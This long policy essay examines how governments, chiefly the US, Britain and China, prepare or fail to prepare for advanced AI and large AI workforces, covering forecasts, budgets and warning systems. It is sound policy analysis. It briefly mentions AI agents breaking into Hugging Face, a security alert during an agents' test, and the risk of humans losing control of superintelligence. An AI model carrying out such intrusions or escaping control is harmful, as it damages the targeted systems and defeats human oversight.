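On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the full text, describes the order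 as partly an attempt to improve AI's reputation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI, and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so it includes a program that predicts which trucks need new brakes.

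The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said it would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure military superiority, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing work continues unchanged, including GenAI.mil, the website where staff use commercial chatbots. The Marine Corps has told its members that the new term covers the same technologies as before, under the same rules. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help it lay out the systems inside its next attack submarine.

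Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a kind of AI that does not yet exist, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, which recounts Breaking Defense's reporting. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the official term more aspirational than accurate.

In most documents, the context will make clear what "Super Intelligence" means. If a report says that Super Intelligence helped a sergeant write an award nomination, readers won't imagine a machine that outthinks humanity. Confusion is more likely in short summaries, which are often all that a busy minister reads. "China will deploy Super Intelligence across its army by 2030" could mean three things, and a president should respond very differently to each: every unit will have a chatbot, the army will have a million competent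 AI staff officers, or China will have built something more capable than any human.

The steering committee may have the same trouble with its own report, because Congress asked it about systems more advanced than any that exist, and the order applies to reports. A draft that followed both literally would have to use "Super Intelligence" for the Pentagon's present systems and for the much more capable ones it should prepare for. The members could avoid this by describing each system's abilities, which would give a budget official far more information than either term. For example, they could write "AI that completes a week of a skilled analyst's work four times out of five, with 100,000 copies available".

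Foreign governments might also misread the term "Super Intelligence". Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence, a state should sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. Chinese specialists will know from reading the executive order that the American term includes truck maintenance software, but in a crisis Chinese leaders may have only hours to judge what an American general means when he says his Super Intelligence is ready. Washington could reduce this risk with little effort by agreeing with Beijing on a separate term for AI beyond human ability and using it in their talks.

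The meaning may change again. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress can change the law. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. A definition limited to the most capable systems would remove much of the confusion, but it could also exempt simpler tools from laws that now apply to all AI. The steering committee's law uses a different definition, from 2018, so the change would not automatically affect the committee's work.

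The law firm concludes that the order changes very little for most companies for now. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House regards anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but he did not mention a penalty.

### The older forecasters

Washington has employed people full-time to think decades ahead. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who draw on all the US intelligence agencies, published its *Global Trends* report about every four years from 1997. Each edition looked roughly 15 to 20 years into the future. The 2021 edition described five possible worlds in 2040, ranging from a revival of the democracies to a global food crisis that forces countries to cooperate.

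In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the group that wrote these reports. She said its draft of the next edition broke the agencies' standards for analysis and pushed a political agenda. Clayton, the chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, now has Gabbard's old job, so he could restart the series.

*Global Trends* came out every four years, too seldom to be much use for planning an AI workforce. That interval is reasonable for studying ageing populations, whose size in 2040 depends largely on people already alive. But if the length of the tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold between editions. A group that tracked early indicators and published a few pages every quarter would have a better chance of keeping up.

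The Pentagon had its own office for long-range analysis, the Office of Net Assessment. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 to 2015, and it became known for studying how the United States and its rivals compared over decades, where each was weak, and how each might react to the other. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities.

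A net assessment of AI workforces would start from America's large advantage in chips and estimate how much of it would survive in practice. American companies might refuse to give up chips that serve paying customers, while Chinese officials might get chips within days but have worse software. The Chinese army might use a mediocre model in every brigade while the Americans were still arguing about whether to approve a better one. Congress told the steering committee to assess rivals' progress and prepare defences against their AI, but did not explicitly ask it to compare the two sides. The committee could still do so if it had enough staff time.

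The secretary has demanded that a rebuilt office follow current priorities, but such an office is most valuable when it studies subjects the secretary has not yet made a priority. Few defence secretaries in 2015, for example, would have asked for a study of a million AI programmers. The demand is still understandable, because officials rarely use studies unrelated to their decisions.

### Britain and China

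Britain's public planning for advanced AI has been more like the older American kind. In 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, AI disrupts the workforce, and in another, a system becomes so general that nobody can test it for every use. Like the scenarios from the Ottawa workshop, the set includes a future in which AI disappoints, so officials who think the excitement is overdone still have a scenario to plan for. The 2024 edition of the defence ministry's long-range survey, *Global Strategic Trends*, looks ahead to 2055.

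The British government can check some of this against evidence, because its AI Security Institute tests new models itself. If a model suddenly completed most of the institute's simulated attacks, officials would have a sign that one of the more dangerous futures was getting closer. RAND's American players and the European officials in similar exercises both wanted that ability. Britain is much weaker in computing power, so it might foresee a human-level AI workforce and still have to rent one from an American company.

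China's best-known public plans are mostly targets for using AI. In 2017, the government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and US intelligence agencies still gave that date in their March 2026 threat assessment, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets fit CNAS's finding that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. They reveal little about what the Chinese army plans in secret, and American security specialist Carlos Perez warns in the Cipher Brief article that China also has models outsiders cannot see.

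The Cipher Brief puts China's public models three to seven months behind the best American ones and argues that this gap matters little in war, because armed forces need years to absorb new technology. It adds that China could make its technology companies work for its army immediately, while the United States would have to pass a bill first. This is exaggerated, given the president's existing powers under the Defense Production Act. But the time needed to absorb technology is a good reason to take China's targets seriously, because an army whose clerks and engineers had used AI agents every day for three years would be much better at using a million more.

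## Why governments seldom plan on these scenarios

The US, British and Chinese governments do not appear to have published plans that state how many AI workers they could run in a war, or which civilian services would give up chips for them. Epoch AI's estimate, the GATE model and RAND's exercises describe things that have not happened, and it is hard to find a budget that changed because of them. By contrast, the Hugging Face break-in involved only about 700 agents, but within months the White House's Super Intelligence Force was considering whether to make AI companies report such incidents. GenAI.mil attracted up to 2 million users a week without a published evaluation, because staff could use it the day it opened.

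Waiting for clear signs of a threat before paying to prepare for it is usually sensible, since most of the things experts worry about never happen. Waiting fails when the preparations take longer than the time between the first clear sign and the event.

### Dates twenty years apart

An official who asks when human-level AI will arrive can get answers about 20 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the later date, based on a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

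The survey counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This demanding standard would exclude an AI that outperformed nearly every programmer and intelligence analyst but was a poor courtroom judge.

The earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for an "automated coder" of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. They consider this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

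Both forecasts could be right because they are about different events. An automated coder is close to the million programmers that Jim Mitre described to the Senate, so an official who worries about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the date forecast for it than to 2050. The two groups also disagree less about software than the headlines suggest. The Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

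Citing the year 2050 also makes AGI sound further off than the underlying forecast implies. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it will come by 2039. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, before the last Columbia-class submarine makes its first patrol. This figure is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions.

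The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the early dates also assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. One author's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Forecasters also revise their timelines faster than ministries can change their plans. Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier in a single quarter. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that forecasts generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. A ministry that had followed these forecasts would have started a programme, cut it and started it again.

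Asking only the people with the best record would not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the answers to 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Governments can plan for an event without knowing when it will happen. Cities near earthquake faults enforce building codes without knowing in which decade the next earthquake will come. They can do this because engineers agree on what an earthquake does to a building. Experts have no such agreement about the effects of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest, another expects people to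 lose control of it, and the third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. Even if all three agreed that human-level AI would arrive in 2032, the first would advise a president to speed up development, the second to stop it, and the third to reform unemployment insurance.

### Definitions, budgets and offices

What counts as human-level AI also keeps changing, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to continue. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that when machines take over a task, its value falls and people turn to other work, so the phrase "every economically valuable task" keeps coming to cover different tasks. They compare AI tests to false summits on a mountain, because each time a machine passes one, researchers see what the test left out.

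A careless reader could therefore find almost any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters thought 95% likely by 2040. The question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. FutureSearch (2026) compares forecasters using a single definition of AGI, which it admits fits some of their forecasts only loosely.

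The Forecasting Research Institute reduces the problem by comparing AI with how well professionals worked in 2025, a fixed standard. A planner can go further and leave AGI out of the scenario. A navy can study what happens when an AI finds flaws in its ships' software as well as its best engineers do, without deciding whether that AI is generally intelligent.

Budget delays are harder to fix. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time. By the time an office gets the ten people it requested to test chatbots, it may need to test thousands of agents working together.

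Governments can spend much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief law of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. It could do the same for AI, but developing experienced testers would take longer. It would be better to write budgets that do not go out of date. For example, a fund for testing the most capable models available would still make sense after six doublings.

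Responsibility for an AI workforce is also split among many agencies. In Washington, the Pentagon would use AI workers in a war, the Energy Department would deal with their electricity needs, and the Labor Department would deal with the people they replaced. The Pentagon's steering committee ends in 2027 and the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report, so neither has permanent responsibility.

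Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related difficulty in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Strengthening a country against AI-enabled attacks takes laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The US government does this badly because it has accumulated so many points at which somebody can block a decision. But restricting an AI company takes only one order from the president. They suspect that this is why restrictions appeal to politicians even when better defences would achieve more.

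Some governments are creating permanent offices. LawAI (2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI security institute, partly to help the government understand what the most advanced models can do. Such an institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but somebody else has to decide which power stations to disconnect. One argument against making a single office responsible for AGI is that the health ministry might then stop thinking about what its hospitals would do without AI.

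### Why a warning may not lead to action

Governments that suffer a surprise attack have usually had warnings. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had many signs of a Japanese attack but could not pick them out from a mass of misleading and irrelevant reports. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that leaders who do not act on intelligence cause the worst failures more often than the people who collect it.

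False alarms further discourage governments from preparing. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilised its army against an Egyptian attack that did not come. The expense made its leaders more reluctant to mobilise in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack.

In a 2013 book, Erik Dahl compared attacks that governments prevented with attacks they did not, and concluded that a warning is most useful when it is specific and reaches leaders who are ready to listen. Most warnings about AI are too general. A minister can't act on "AGI could arrive within five years", but she would know whom to call if she heard that a model released last week can break into the software that 300 of her hospitals use. Even a specific warning can fail, as one did in June 2026 when OpenAI's staff saw a security alert from the agents' test and let the test continue.

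Companies hold most of the information that would make a warning specific. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on how fast its research was accelerating, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) finds that even Europe's duty to report incidents has important limits. It argues that regulators should interpret the duty according to the law's purpose, so that events like the July break-in are reported. Its two other examples of the danger are a May incident involving the software package distributor RubyGems and the June breach of the Australian health portal.

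Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model works or how an attack succeeded would help thieves. But they could tell a government in confidence, as they already do when they let American officials test their models.

When companies do warn that AGI is close, officials have reason to discount the warning. Suppose a company close to AGI would issue a public warning 90% of the time, and a company nowhere near it 60% of the time, because warnings impress investors. A minister who thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was close should raise that to only about 14% after hearing the warning.

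Cass-Beggs and da Mota also advise caution about companies' claims, but they note that similar dates are plausible according to whistleblowers, prediction markets and independent experts. The AI Futures Project adds that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, outsiders would see that as a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. The fact that some insiders do expect one must therefore be some evidence for it.

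Officials may also find the subject embarrassing. Unlike a colleague who asks for ammunition, an official who asks for money to prepare for an AI uprising risks her reputation. The evidence for this is thin, since people rarely record that they avoided a subject because it sounded like science fiction. There is better evidence that politicians want to see harm before they act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how members of Congress from California opposed a state AI safety bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and also called for rules based on empirical evidence.

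That standard is fair for a law that restricts what a company can sell, but it is too strict for planning, which restricts nobody. Defence ministries, for example, plan how to repel an invasion before one happens.

Finally, a government committed to speed may think this kind of planning would slow it down. Hegseth has told the Pentagon in a memo that moving too slowly is a larger risk than imperfect alignment, and an official who reads it probably won't propose a study of how to shut down 100,000 AI workers. Hegseth's priority may be correct if the experts who expect the first superintelligence to dominate are right. But the country that adopts AI fastest will depend on it soonest, so it most needs a plan in case the AI fails. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the American public turned against nuclear power. A similar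 accident with AI could slow adoption far more than planning would.

### The case for a low priority

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons for governments to spend their money on something other than planning for these scenarios. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how organisations work as separate steps. A breakthrough in methods can happen in a month, but the other two steps have taken decades with every earlier technology of this kind.

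Electric power is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little by just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To gain more, they had to rebuild around production lines, and then hire and train workers differently.

Dangerous work changes even more slowly. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. After a few failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand years of trials, and armed forces might well do the same.

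Counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If they are right, a ministry that acquired 350,000 AI workers would spend years working out how to use them. Its staff would gradually move into specifying, monitoring and auditing the AI's work, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines, and the government could adapt as this happened.

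The history of AI forecasts supports governments' reluctance to plan on these scenarios. In 1956, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A government that relied on his forecast would have prepared for machines that did not arrive by 1985.

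Acting on one confident forecast can do real damage. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. A health ministry that had closed its training programmes in 2016 would now have too few radiologists and would need most of a decade to train more.

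A government that expects superintelligence may want to limit the best models to a few companies for security reasons. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, that limit will have left the whole economy dependent on a few models with the same flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because most computers ran Windows.

Their argument has limits, two of which they state. They exclude military AI because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. They also acknowledge in the 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to reorganise an office before causing harm. Their case for slow change therefore applies well to a large workforce of AI clerks but much less to one of AI hackers. For hacking, they argue separately that defenders can use the same tools and usually have better access to their own systems.

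*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Electric motors, for example, did not design better electric motors. A government cannot wait for the next model to settle this dispute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that many people took up the theory that AI is normal technology after GPT-5 disappointed them, and says that they may have misunderstood it. The theory concerns how societies absorb technology, so the strength or weakness of a single model cannot confirm or refute it.

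### Being unprepared if it comes

When RAND launched its work on AGI, Mitre and Joel Predd argued that assuming AGI away risks leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". They meant that officials would have no ideas to draw on and no time to develop them. If a president doesn't think about who controls a million AI workers until the day a company announces them, he will probably accept the first plan he is given, which may be the company's.

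This is a good argument for paying some people to think about the problem, which is cheap. It does not by itself justify spending billions, because the same argument applies to a large asteroid strike. Justifying more spending would require evidence that human-level AI is more likely, or closer, than most officials assume.

Some of that evidence comes from the experts' forecasting errors. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The institute's earlier research found the same on three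 other tests.

The programming result is weaker than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a comment under the Institute's post points out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that programming puzzles are easy to score, unlike most professional work. Still, experts' forecasts have mostly been too late, so an official who uses their median should probably allow for earlier dates.

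The experts have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. On average, they now see a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as agriculture was, and another 11% chance that it will be as important as the rise of humans. Most defence plans account for possibilities that informed people consider this likely, although the experts may be wrong and their estimates do not imply that the change would be violent.

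### What a small probability is worth

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would cut the losses from an AI disaster by 10%. If the disaster would otherwise cost $500 billion, the preparations save $50 billion when it happens and nothing when it does not. On average, they pay for themselves if

probability of the disaster > cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss avoided)

Here that is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

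| Change to the example | Expected cost | Saving in a disaster | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| The disaster would cost $5 trillion | $1 billion | $500 billion | 0.2% |
| The preparations avoid only 1% of the loss | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| The government must pay every year for ten years | $10 billion | $50 billion | 20% over the decade |
| The preparations have a 1% chance of provoking a $200 billion crisis | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
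| The preparations also save $600 million from ordinary cyberattacks | $0.4 billion | $50 billion | 0.8% |

The formula uses the probability of the disaster, which is lower than the probability of AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to prepare. In this example, a 5% chance of AGI justifies the spending only if AGI would have at least a 40% chance of leading to the disaster. The median expert's estimate implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, in which case a 10% chance of AGI leading to the disaster would be enough, provided that preparations paid for now still worked in 2039.

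Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has such records or rules for AI disasters. The estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by factors of ten or more. If serious people's estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, some fall below a threshold of 2% and others above it, so the formula gives no clear answer.

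The formula cannot supply the probability, but officials can use it to find out what they disagree about. Two officials who disagree about AGI may discover that they both put the risk above 2%, and that their disagreement is over whether the preparations would avoid 10% of the loss or 1%. They can test the preparations in an exercise or in a few hospitals without first agreeing on a date for AGI.

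The table also shows how the preparations could be justified without settling the dispute. If they prevented $1 billion in losses from ordinary cyberattacks, they would pay for themselves even if AGI never came.

### Preparing without an agreed date

Sceptics and worriers already recommend many of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call for "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, more technical experts in government, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. RAND's players asked for the same kind of policy in Robot Insurgency. Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, favours policies that are good across as many timelines as possible.

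For an AI workforce, one such measure is a list of the services that depend on AI. A government would need the list in a war, and a hospital could use it after an ordinary software failure. A government could also agree with data center owners on prices for emergency computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Experts in both camps support these measures, so disagreement among them can't explain the delay. The proposals need funding and someone responsible for carrying them out more than they need another forecast.

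Other measures help in one future and do harm in another. Publishing model weights strengthens defenders if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a dangerous system impossible to recall. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. To do this, a government needs to decide what evidence would justify a change, and it should decide before it has a reason to dismiss that evidence.

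The AI Futures Project wrote a detailed story, *AI 2027*, and later compared it with events. In August 2026 it judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the story's speed. The story was close on the automation of programming but wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects as predicted. A general could have used the story as a checklist to see which of his assumptions to revise, but if he had used it as a plan, he would have prepared for a Chinese programme that did not exist. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a specific story can be valuable even if it is unlikely, because vague predictions are hard to prove wrong.

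The *AI 2027* team graded its own work, so a government would do better to collect signposts from both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the sceptical side, predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. If it did, a sceptical ministry would have reason to reconsider, based on a test chosen by fellow sceptics.

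A signpost also has to appear early enough for a government to prepare. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for AI that can complete a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, 80% of the time. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, the government has to start when AI can complete tasks of two and a half hours, one sixty-fourth as long. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on software tasks at that success rate, so this government would already be late. Cutting its preparation time to one year would move the signpost to 20 hours, and that may be easier than improving its forecasts.

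Some of that preparation is hiring and training people, which is hard to rush. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee very advanced AI, and that they must start before such AI exists. Bullock (2026), who wrote the essay with Christoph Winter, recommends building that capacity while avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. This should appeal to a government committed to rapid AI development, because it does not slow developers down.

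Larger commitments could wait for evidence. Congress could pass a law that takes effect only if two independent laboratories find that a model can complete a week of skilled work four times out of five, for less than a person would cost. The law might then release money to protect water and power companies and require AI companies to report how many agents they are running. Legislators could support it whether they expect the condition to be met next year or never.

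Companies would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, for instance by keeping their best model from the testers. The law would need to cover unreleased models and punish concealment. A president might also find the trigger inconvenient when it came, so the money should be released automatically unless he explained in writing to Congress why it should not be.

A trigger will sometimes go off by mistake, because a test has errors or its answers were in the model's training data. Israel's response to a false alarm in 1973 was expensive enough to discourage it from responding to the next one. The first step should therefore be cheap, perhaps a two-week review by people with access to the model, with large sums spent only if they confirm the result. A government could pay for several such reviews of false alarms and still take the next alarm seriously.
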